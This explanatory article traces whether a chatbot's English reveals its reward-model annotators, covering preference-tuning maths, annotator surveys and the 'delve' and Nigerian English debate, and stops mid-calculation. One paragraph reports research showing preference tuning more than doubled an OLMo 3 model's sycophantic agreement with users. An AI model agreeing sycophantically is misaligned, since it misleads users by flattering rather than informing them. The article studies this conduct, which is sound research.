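# Can a reward model's style of English reveal who its annotators were?

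## Reward models, annotators, register and dialect

A reward model is a language model that developers have trained to score answers. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a single number, and a higher number stands for a better answer. To produce the training data, paid annotators compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, though sometimes another language model does the choosing. Training raises the scores of the preferred answers. A chatbot trained against those scores moves towards answers that score well, in wording as well as in content.

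People from different places and backgrounds word things differently, so a chatbot's prose might carry traces of the annotators whose choices trained its reward model. Several people have tried to infer annotators' backgrounds from it, most famously in the claim that ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" came from annotators in Nigeria. It is an open question whether the English that a reward model scores highly can reveal which population's choices trained it.

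A model's English is a tempting source of evidence about its annotators because developers disclose little about them, while anyone who can type a prompt can get text from the model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Two projects from 2022 gave demographics for their annotators, but the documents for recent models gave none. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on twelve indicators of openness about how they acquire data, including one on the pay, location and legal protection of data workers. The average score was 31%. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology and found that they, too, often omit annotators' language proficiency and social background.

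### From base model to tuned model

Development starts with a base model, a language model trained only to continue text, most of it from the web. All training after that is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the SFT model then produces pairs of answers to each prompt and annotators pick one from each pair. Their recorded choices are the preference data.

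Turning picks into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1))}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two answers, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and exp is the exponential function. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer to the second. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible under this formula.

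A score therefore has no meaning on its own. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best chatbot developers could train on those scores either. If a reward model gives 4.2 to an answer in Nigerian English, that score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score for the same answer in another variety of English.

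In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the SFT model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high scorers. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, since without one it could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. This trade-off has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write as follows:

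$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(\beta \cdot r(x, y))$$

The term π_base(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π_r(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the tuned model. The number β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. At β = 0 nothing changes, and a large β lets the reward dominate. Rafailov and colleagues write 1/β where Christian and colleagues write β. *Z*ₓ is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to *x* add up to one. The formula therefore multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer up or down according to the answer's score, though real training only approximates this. Despite the label "base", the starting model is normally the SFT model, which has already been trained on the example answers.

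Suppose two answers are identical except that one has "purchase" and the other "buy", and annotators pick "purchase" 55% of the time. By Bradley-Terry, the gap in score is about 0.2. With β = 5, the reweighting multiplies the odds of "purchase" against "buy" by exp(5 × 0.2), or roughly 2.7. If the starting model produced the two answers equally often, the tuned model produces "purchase" about 73% of the time. Tuning can thus amplify a slight preference. But if the starting model produced "purchase" only 20% of the time, the tuned model reaches about 40%. It still writes "buy" more often, so a reader of its output would wrongly conclude that annotators had favoured "buy".

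Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the chatbot on the preference data in one step and aims at the same solution. A reward model is still there implicitly, because anyone can solve the reweighting formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

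where *c*(*x*) is a constant for each prompt. In words, an answer's reward shows in how much more probable it has become since the starting model.

### Register and dialect

A register is a way of using language that belongs to a situation, while a dialect belongs to a group of speakers. A woman who writes "I would be grateful for an early reply" to her bank and "text me back" to her sister is changing register. "Outwith" is a dialect word, which Scots use where most other English speakers use "outside", and a Scottish solicitor may use it both in a contract and at dinner. People switch between many registers in a day, but most have only one dialect or a few, and they keep much of it in every situation.

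Dialect is better evidence of where annotators come from than register is. The word "outwith" in a chatbot's answers would point to Scotland. A phrase like "I would be grateful for an early reply" is typical of formal letters, which people write in every country where they write English, so it doesn't help identify a particular one.

Register and dialect are hard to separate in practice, mainly because formal school English can be both. It is a register everywhere, the one teachers reward and examiners expect. In some countries it is also the usual written variety, because people learn English chiefly at school and speak other languages, or a local creole or pidgin, at home. In Nigeria, for example, English is the language of government and schooling, while much daily conversation is in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Nigerian Pidgin. People in such countries use casual English too, but a collection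 of their text can easily contain a larger share of formal writing than one from the United States, where people also use English for everyday conversation and personal notes.

The mix of registers in a collection can have a large effect on word counts. For example, a word might appear ten times per million words in formal prose and once per million in casual prose, in each of two countries. If formal prose makes up 80% of the text from one country and 20% of the text from the other, the word will be nearly three times as frequent in the first country's text (8.2 per million against 2.8). A researcher who compared the totals would mistake this for a difference in dialect. Only a comparison within one register, such as newspaper editorials from both countries, would expose the mistake.

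Some varieties of English are hard to classify as either register or dialect. The English of lawyers or university graduates belongs to a social group, like a dialect, but its members use it mainly at work, like a register. Developers may hire annotators for their education or their command of written English, so if those annotators prefer polished prose, the preference could come from their country, their degree or the job they think they are doing.

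### Working back from text to population

If annotators did influence a chatbot's English, the influence would have started in the population they were hired from and reached the chatbot in several steps. The annotators' individual tastes and the developer's written guidelines would have shaped their choices. Those choices would have trained the reward model, which was then used to tune the model that wrote the text. Tracing the text to its annotators means working backwards through these steps, and at almost every step several different causes could have produced the same result.

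Text is fairly direct evidence about the tuned model that produced it. A researcher can collect thousands of answers and count how often each word appears, as long as the prompts stay constant, since a request for a cover letter and a request for a joke bring out different registers.

Recovering the reward from the tuned model is harder because the formula for the implicit reward also requires the probabilities of the starting (SFT) model. A company that sells access to a finished chatbot doesn't have to release its SFT model. Without that model, a count of the chatbot's words combines the effects of the annotators' choices with those of the web text and example answers used in earlier training.

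Inferring annotators' choices from a reward model is difficult for different reasons. Reward models start as language models and keep some of their original biases, so part of any score may not come from the annotators' choices. The preference data also record which answer was chosen, but not why. If the formal answers in the data happened to be the accurate ones, the reward model can learn to score formality highly even though no annotator cared about it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) lists such spurious correlations among the ways unknown social biases enter reward models. Finally, the Bradley-Terry formula pools all the annotators' choices, which hides differences between annotators. If 100 annotators each choose "purchase" 55% of the time, the total is the same as if 55 always chose it and 45 never did, though the second group might well come from two countries.

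Annotators' choices can reflect their guidelines rather than their own tastes. Chalkidis lists clarity, conciseness, grammatical correctness and politeness among the qualities that developers ask for, and these already describe a register fairly well. An annotator who follows such instructions will pick the clear, polite answer even if she would rather read another. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI also screened applicants partly by how well their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers, so the chosen annotators' tastes were to some degree the researchers'. In its 2022 work, Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely for themselves. But it discarded every comparison in which the annotator had marked the weakest available degree of preference, which is how people would mark a mild liking for one phrasing over another.

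Some projects do ask annotators for their personal preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) had 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose according to their individual opinion. The project's description notes that annotators elsewhere often follow an external rubric. Data based on personal preferences would give a much better chance of tracing a reward model to its annotators.

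Even if we know the annotators' tastes, we still have to infer which population they came from. Their liking for a phrase is evidence that they were Nigerian only to the extent that Nigerians would choose it more often than the Kenyans, Filipinos or Americans the developer might have hired instead. Educated people in all four countries may well like formal prose, so a preference for it is a poor clue, however strongly it shows in the text.

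### Choosing an answer and writing one

Most annotation involves only what people prefer, not how they write, though arguments about annotators' English often treat the two as the same. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each prompt. For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, they wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers from the model. Annotators in either project could pass on their taste without writing any part of an answer, and that taste need not match how they write. Someone who writes short, plain messages may still choose an elaborate answer because it looks more expert.

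Annotators can also choose only among forms that the model already produces, because both candidate answers come from a model. If "outwith" never appears in a candidate answer, Scottish annotators' choices can't directly teach the reward model that Scots like the word. Language models readily produce answers that differ in formality, length and politeness, so annotators can show their preferences in register. Their choices could therefore plausibly pass a taste in register on to a chatbot, but are unlikely to pass on a dialect.

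Annotators who write example answers for a model to imitate in supervised fine-tuning are an exception, because their own vocabulary, grammar and dialect go directly into the training data. A developer may still narrow the range of English beforehand. Chalkidis reports that Meta tested the people who wrote answers for Llama 2 on grammar and writing style, and that reviewers then approved each answer. To a smaller extent, annotators' own phrasing can also enter the preference data through edits. For Llama 3, annotators could rewrite the answer they had chosen, and the edited version then ranked above both originals.

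The share of this human writing in a given model's training data is usually unknown, but it has been falling. Meta stated that most of the post-training data for Llama 3 came from models. In Anthropic's "constitutional" method, introduced in 2022, a model supplies feedback based on a list of written principles. Where that method replaces human choices, the preferences come directly from a model and a document, and any annotators could have influenced them only through that model or earlier ones.

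## Who the annotators are, and how much is on record

Before trusting a method that uses a reward model's English to infer who its annotators were, researchers have to test it on reward models whose annotators are known. Such models are rare. OpenAI and Anthropic published surveys of some of their annotators between 2020 and 2022, and a few research datasets record who made each choice.

### OpenAI's surveys

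The closest available record for ChatGPT covers the annotators of its forerunner, InstructGPT. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI used 40 annotators for InstructGPT, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the model, reports a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of them answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe had 5% each. These percentages fit 18 answers to the nationality question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries.

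One respondent was therefore from an African country, and none was Nigerian or Kenyan. But more than half of the annotators didn't answer. If two of the 40 were Nigerian and chance alone decided who replied, both would be missing from the 18 answers about 30% of the time. The survey is good evidence against a mostly Nigerian workforce but weak evidence against a few Nigerians. A few people matter in a group this small. The reward model's training data covered 33,207 prompts, or about 830 per annotator if they shared the work equally.

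Chalkidis later described the annotators as based mainly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%), but the published results don't include where people lived. The 53% is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and the 17% is the share with American nationality. Ten respondents called themselves Southeast Asian, but only four were Filipino. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian entry, so some of the Bangladeshis probably picked the nearest label. Grouping Filipinos and Bangladeshis together matters for dialect because English in the Philippines developed mainly from American English, and English in Bangladesh mainly from British English.

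Nearly nine in ten respondents had an undergraduate or master's degree, so a liking for formal prose would be unsurprising whatever their nationality. The example answers that annotators wrote were short, averaging 38 tokens (words or parts of words) for prompts written by annotators and 88 for prompts from customers. They total roughly 600,000 tokens, about the length of a handful of novels.

For an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to write summaries, 21 annotators answered a similar survey. Of these, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. The American share fell to 17% for InstructGPT, though with so few replies, chance could explain part of the drop. Even so, the first survey would not have been a safe guide to the second model's annotators, although the same company hired both groups within about two years.

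### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

Anthropic's annotators are easier to locate, because most came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, and Anthropic took only MTurk workers based in the United States. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports survey answers from 115 general workers and 28 "select" workers, with whom the company was in daily contact. Among the select workers, those from MTurk usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons, and people hired through Upwork supplied the rest. The published survey results cover gender, age, ethnicity, education and a few other traits, but not nationality or first language. 82% of the general workers and 68% of the select workers were white, and about two-thirds of each group had a college degree or more.

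Anthropic also released the comparisons, so anyone can train a reward model on choices made mostly by people in the United States and check whether a tracing method places the annotators there. A method that pointed to Lagos or Manila would have failed. The data don't show which annotator made which choice, so they can't support a finer test.

Meta described its annotation procedures for Llama 2 in detail but disclosed almost nothing about the annotators, not even their number or countries. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 27,540 example answers and 1,418,091 comparisons. Meta tested candidates' writing and had them grade and rank answers to 31 questions, passing those who agreed with its own team on more than 26. Reviewers could correct grammar, structure and style in the example answers before approving them.

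A full staff list would not have identified all the annotators either, because Meta also trained its reward models on other organisations' data. Its own comparisons made up just under half of the 2.9 million it had collected. The rest included Anthropic's data, 176,625 comparisons from OpenAI's summary project and more than a million from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The choices behind the Llama 2 reward models therefore came from several groups of people, possibly including users of programming forums.

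Even developers may not know who their annotators are. Many hire through vendors, and Meta found that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different model performance, though it didn't name the vendors. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a fact-checking dataset, used 25 workers from the vendor Appen. Their average age was 42 and 64% were women, but Appen didn't share their locations or nationalities.

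### Datasets that record who chose

Two research datasets come much closer to what researchers would need to test tracing. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored 68,371 answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every score links to a profile that includes the participant's countries of birth and residence, education and proficiency in English. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the scores reflect personal taste.

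PRISM has limits as a test of English style. Its participants all speak English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length wouldn't sway the scores, but such short answers leave little room for differences in register. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, where content could easily affect the scores more than phrasing.

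Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with most people in agreement. Matching the participant's own values averaged 54, and those ratings varied much more. Knowing that an annotator values fluency is therefore little help in identifying their population, though people may still disagree about which answers are fluent. These ratings also correlated only weakly with the ones participants gave after their conversations.

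The second dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 annotators from five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how different people chose when given the same prompt. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which could help researchers tell whether they preferred an answer for its wording or its advice.

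Only about 79,000 of the dataset's 233,319 comparisons are in English, because 66% are in other languages. The candidate answers all came from Meta's Llama models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* explains that the developers prompted the model to produce varied answers because ordinary sampling gave answers too alike in the values they expressed. They didn't set out to vary dialect, so the choices can show which of Llama's ways of writing Indian and American annotators prefer, but they show much less about whether either group prefers its own English.

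Both datasets are exceptions because their makers wanted to study differences between people. A company building a chatbot usually wants one reward model that works for everybody, so it has less reason to record who chose what. Researchers can still use these two datasets to train reward models on the choices of known groups and check whether the groups can be told apart.

### What the Kenyan workers did for OpenAI

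Kenyan workers were paid less than two dollars an hour to label passages of text for OpenAI. A common account wrongly says that they ranked ChatGPT's answers. The story comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo's (2023) investigation for TIME magazine, which drew on internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. Beginning in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers read and labelled them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Workers described quotas of 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. Sama ended the work early and delivered its last batch in March 2022.

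OpenAI used the labels to train a detector of toxic text, which it built into ChatGPT to catch harmful answers. OpenAI confirmed that the work also helped remove toxic material from training data. Perrigo's account does not describe the workers choosing between two chatbot answers or writing example answers.

This difference is decisive for tracing because a worker who labels a passage as sexual violence records its subject, not whether she likes its phrasing. Her taste therefore can't reach a reward model through these labels. The labels could still affect a model's English by removing text. If the workers, or the detector trained on their labels, misclassified slang or dialect as abuse, the filter would make those forms rarer, but it would not teach a chatbot to write like a Kenyan.

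The TIME report on Sama describes a different job from ranking answers, so it doesn't show that East Africans shaped ChatGPT's prose, though people often cite it as evidence that they did. Kenyans may still have ranked answers for OpenAI. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing partners, and Scale AI could have supplied annotators from many countries.

### The workforce in 2025 and 2026

Data work in Kenya continued after Sama gave up this kind of contract. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, written for the technology site 404 Media, Koebler (2026) reported from Nairobi that nearly everyone he spoke to had done data labelling or content moderation or knew someone who had. Many workers earn a few dollars a day, and some have formed a Data Labelers Association to campaign for better pay and mental health care. These are one reporter's impressions from a few days in the country, so they show that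 the work is widespread but don't measure its size.

They also show how many different jobs "training AI" covers. Michael Geoffrey Asia, the association's secretary general, used to spend eight hours a day describing what happened in each frame of pornographic videos. In a second job, he posed as an AI companion and exchanged sexual messages with people he believed were in the United States. The video work did not involve judging English answers. The second job required him to write English all day, but in personas an algorithm assigned, so those messages are a poor guide to how he writes himself. Thousands of Kenyans could therefore work in the industry without influencing a chatbot's English.

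Developers also hire people in North America, some of them for low hourly pay, and increasingly look for specialists such as programmers and doctors. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's country and level of education. PRISM paid £9 an hour. As specialists do more of the annotation, a reward model's preferences may come to reflect professional training more than nationality.

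The mix of countries can also change abruptly, as it did when Scale AI's platform Remotasks withdrew from Nigeria. A developer that collects preference data over many months may therefore train a single reward model on choices from a changing set of populations.

### Models as annotators

Models now do much of the writing and choosing, with no annotator involved. For Llama 2, Meta's staff compared 180 human-written example answers with answers from the model they had just fine-tuned, and found that the model's were often as good. Meta concluded that it could spend more of its annotators' time on comparisons and less on writing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta collected new human preferences and used its latest models to produce new example answers. Preferences the model had learned in one round could then shape the example answers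 in the next.

OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, goes further. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how its developers made the "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers. They began with about 2.3 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the prompts came from real users, but other models wrote the answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered the chat and safety prompts, and QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered many of the mathematics and code prompts.

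The developers then tuned the model on preferences with DPO, using 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired an answer from Qwen 3 32B, another Alibaba model, with one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a version about fifty times smaller. They marked the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller one's as rejected, without having a person or model compare the two. This method, called delta learning, relies on the larger model being generally better, so that the model being trained can learn from the contrast even if neither answer is excellent. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, programs checked mathematics and code, and a language model judged some of the other answers.

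The pairs still record a preference. DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, in style as well as in reasoning. If the larger Qwen model wrote "purchase" more often than the smaller one, OLMo 3 would learn to favour "purchase". A researcher who tried to trace that preference to a group of annotators would be mistaken, because no people were asked to choose between the answers. The developers removed some signs of where the text came from by filtering out example answers that mentioned other AI companies, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning. Such filters would not remove ordinary habits of English wording.

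Another version of OLMo 3 shows that a human-looking preference can arise in this way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the model's preference data consisted of 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 machine-made multi-turn conversations. Preference tuning more than doubled the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter model sycophantically agreed with users. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. No annotator chose any of these answers, though a natural explanation for sycophancy is that annotators like to be agreed with. The experiment measured agreement, not register, but a preference for certain wording could spread in the same way.

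Human annotators may still have influenced such a model indirectly, because Alibaba and DeepSeek could have trained their own models partly on human preferences. Even a perfect trace might therefore lead past the Allen Institute to annotators hired by a company in another country, and from there perhaps to the annotators of yet another model.

Other projects mix human and machine choices. For the open reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers combined people's labels with labels from many models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Each model received almost the same guidelines as the human annotators and up to eight comparisons that were already labeled, so some human taste could carry over through the examples. The human annotators' guidelines also contained sentences about using language models, which the developers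 had to delete from the models' version, so some labels attributed to people may have been influenced by a chatbot.

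## The word "delve" and the claim about Nigerian English

The best-known attempt to trace a chatbot's English to its annotators rests on the word "delve". On 8 April 2024, the technology investor Paul Graham wrote on X that he had noticed the word in an email from someone proposing a project. He called it "a sign that text was written by ChatGPT". According to the Nigerian news site TheCable (2024), he also argued that people use such words only in writing, when they want to sound clever.

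The post drew more than 10 million views, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. Nigerians posted many angry replies, often saying that "delve" was an ordinary word to them. Some feared being accused of cheating, and the journalist Ruona Meyer wrote that a brother doing postgraduate work was already facing such accusations.

Several replies attributed the use of "delve" to how people learn English. Stephanie Busari, an editor at CNN, wrote that people who learn it as a second language tend to speak it more formally. Another user described "written-first" words, which people read before they hear them in conversation. Graham answered that formal language in essays and emails is usually a mistake, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT*. He and many of his critics disagreed about whether formal words are good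 style but agreed that "delve" is formal, so its use is a matter of register at least as much as dialect. The magazine editor Wale Lawal gave "razz", "one kind" and "jazz" as examples of distinctively Nigerian English. Nigerians coined these terms or gave them new meanings, and they are not among the words people complain that ChatGPT overuses.

About a week after Graham's post, the journalist Alex Hern brought annotators into the dispute in a Guardian column. The programmer Willison (2024) summarised the argument on his blog. Companies like OpenAI often outsource annotation to countries like Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. When annotators there vote for the best answers, they may be teaching the models to favour Nigerian English. Willison called this "a pretty solid theory".

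An essay excerpted in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't involve annotators. It attributes "delve" to web text. Nigeria has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, so a model trained on the whole internet could pick up Nigerian habits there. Hern also links the word to Nigeria, but only his explanation involves reward models. Counting "delve" in ChatGPT's answers can't distinguish between the two explanations.

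### How annotators could have spread the word

A model trained on web text already produces "delve" now and then, so some of the answers that annotators compared would have contained it. If Nigerian annotators very slightly preferred those answers, while Americans were indifferent or found the word stilted, a reward model would learn the preference and tuning would amplify it. This account also explains why chatbots might pick up "delve" and not "razz", since annotators can choose only among words that appear in the model's answers.

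Nigerians would not have to be a majority of the annotators to influence a reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a study of how reward models favor lists, bold text and emojis, found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the preference data could significantly bias a reward model. A verb is much less conspicuous than an emoji, so the figure may not apply to vocabulary, but it weakens the objection that a small group of annotators could never matter.

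The account depends on two conditions. First, enough Nigerians must have compared answers for OpenAI. There is no public record of that, and OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT had no Nigerians among its few respondents. Second, Nigerians must choose answers containing "delve" more often than annotators from other countries do. Anyone can investigate this without a company's help, and Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have come closest to doing so.

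### Searching for "delve" in different Englishes

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) first searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They set aside words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept the 21 words that ChatGPT used more than the human authors had, including "intricate", "realm", "underscores" and four forms of "delve". "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words in PubMed, and appeared 183 times per million in ChatGPT's abstracts.

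To check Hern's explanation, they looked the words up in the International Corpus of English, a set of collections of texts from different English-speaking countries, most of about a million words. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety of English, and concluded that the corpus did not support his explanation.

That negative result is weak, because "delve" is rare everywhere. In Juzek and Ward's counts, its four forms together appear about three times per million words in Wikipedia and four times in a collection of mostly news. If people in some country used the word twice as often, a million-word collection of their English would hold about seven examples instead of three or four, and chance alone often produces a gap that small. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, likewise found too few cases in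 Nigerian text and in Llama's answers to connect the two.

Comparing a chatbot's whole vocabulary with human writing gives far more data. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, had GPT-4o mini rephrase journal abstracts from 2020 and recorded which words it added or dropped. They then estimated how much of the wording in abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, already resembled the rephrased versions. The share was about 9% for the United States and other English-dominant countries and at most 1% for Russia. This is hard to reconcile with a specifically African origin for ChatGPT's vocabulary as a whole, at least in academic prose. But the share also varied greatly by subject. It was 17% in economics and management and below 1% in mathematics, so part of the difference between countries could come from what their researchers publish on. The result also doesn't rule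 out that a few words, including "delve", came from somewhere else.

Juzek and Ward also tried to find out when in training these words appear. They ran the human and ChatGPT abstracts through a base and a tuned version of Llama 2 and measured per-word entropy, which they treat as a gauge of how unexpected a text is to a model. The base model's scores were almost equal (1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's), while the tuned model's were lower for ChatGPT's abstracts (0.89) than for the human ones (1.05). Post-training had evidently moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style. But the measurement covers the whole style, not only these words, and it can't separate the effect of annotators' choices from that of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

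Juzek and Ward's first experiment with people was inconclusive. They recruited 201 participants in India and showed them pairs of abstracts about the same research, one of which ChatGPT had written with at least three of the 21 words. When that abstract had "delve" in its opening sentence, participants chose the other one about 58% of the time. They showed no clear preference in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a mark of AI writing. If so, the word has become nearly useless for this kind of experiment, since the people who compared answers for the first ChatGPT in 2022 had no such association. The design was also flawed because forcing ChatGPT to use a word like "surpasses" where it doesn't fit makes the abstract worse.

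Single words are unstable clues to who the annotators were. When Juzek and Ward repeated the writing task with the newer GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 per million, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. An investigator would conclude that a certain group of annotators had lost most of its influence or gained influence, depending on which of the two words they took as the group's trace.

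### Thirty pairs of abstracts and 400 participants

For their second study, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared word frequencies in text from a base model and its tuned counterpart. They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had the Base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue each first half. After GPT-4o removed stray comments and repetitions, they had more than two million words from each version.

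"Nuanced" rose the most proportionally, from 0.6 per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the tuned model's. The exact ratio is unreliable because the base model used the word only once or twice, but the tuned model used it more than a hundred times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million. A few words rose because of the subject matter, such as "radar", which was the topic of several abstracts. Still, 28 of 32 words that earlier researchers had named as typical of AI were more frequent in the tuned model's text.

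Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text that contains such words. They had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Each word in a version scored the percentage by which its frequency had risen from Base to Instruct, divided by 1,000, and the version's score was the sum. One use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, while one use of "of" adds almost nothing. For each abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one of similar length, then kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

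Because of the backlash against "delve", the researchers had first thrown out every version containing any of the 21 words from their earlier study. Participants therefore never judged "delve" itself, and the experiment tested only whether they liked words similar to it.

The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific from a list of 29 countries where English is official or widely used, including Nigeria and Kenya. Ninety per cent of the participants were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each saw 20 of the pairs and chose the abstract they preferred overall. The researchers excluded 187 people, most for missing an instruction hidden in the text to click a particular button, and others for answering too few items or reading impossibly fast. That left 213 people and 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the word-heavy version over the plain one 52.4% of the time.

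### Testing the 52.4%

The experiment had no comparison group, and this limitation matters most for tracing annotators. If 400 Americans had been given the same choices, they might also have scored 52.4%, and the preference would then not indicate where annotators live. Juzek and Ward nevertheless contrast the tastes of annotators, whom they place mainly in the Global South, with those of users who dislike words such as "delve". Their experiment can't support that contrast because it measured only one side of it.

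The 52.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, even of a general preference. The study's main test, a chi-square test, gives a less than 1 in 100 chance that coin flips would produce a split this uneven. But it treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, when each participant supplied about 19 ratings and each pair of abstracts received about 135. If a handful of the word-heavy abstracts happened to be better written, hundreds of ratings would lean the same way for a reason unrelated to vocabulary.

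Juzek and Ward therefore also fitted a mixed model, which estimates the average preference while allowing for differences between people and between pairs. It put the average at 0.524, with a published test value of *z* = 33.2. A *z* value counts how many standard errors separate an estimate from some reference point, and anything above about 2 conventionally counts as significant. Here, however, the reference point was 0, so the test rules out only the idea that nobody ever picks the word-heavy version. Indifference would be 0.5. The right comparison follows from the published figures:

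$$\text{standard error} = \frac{0.524}{33.2} \approx 0.016, \qquad z = \frac{0.524 - 0.5}{0.016} \approx 1.5$$

If people were indifferent, a result at least this far from 0.5 would occur about 13% of the time. The data are consistent with a true preference anywhere between about 49% and 56%. Rounding in the published numbers is much too small to change this conclusion. The participants leaned towards the word-heavy versions of these 30 pairs, but the study doesn't establish that similar people would lean the same way on other abstracts.

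The pairs containing "nuanced" add to the doubt. Participants chose the word-heavy version 46.6% of the time in those pairs, against 54.5% in the others. The averages imply about eight such pairs, so a few clumsy abstracts could explain the difference, and Juzek and Ward had not planned the comparison. They suggest that "nuanced", like "delve", had begun to stand out as an AI word, which may be right. But "nuanced" rose more than any other word from Base to Instruct, so it should have been among the most popular if annotators' preferences for words had caused the rises.

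The two versions in a pair also differed in more than the listed words. Llama generated both, and a version full of "underscore" and "reliance" may also contain sentence structures that people like. Juzek and Ward read through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of this kind, though they don't rule it out.

### From a slight preference to an overused word

Suppose that the preference is real and that 52.4% is exactly right. It might seem far too small to explain a word's becoming many times more frequent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a gap in reward equal to its log-odds, and the reweighting formula multiplies that gap by β, the weight of the reward in tuning, before taking the exponential:

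$$\log \frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096, \qquad e^{1 \times 0.096} \approx 1.1, \qquad e^{20 \times 0.096} \approx 6.8$$

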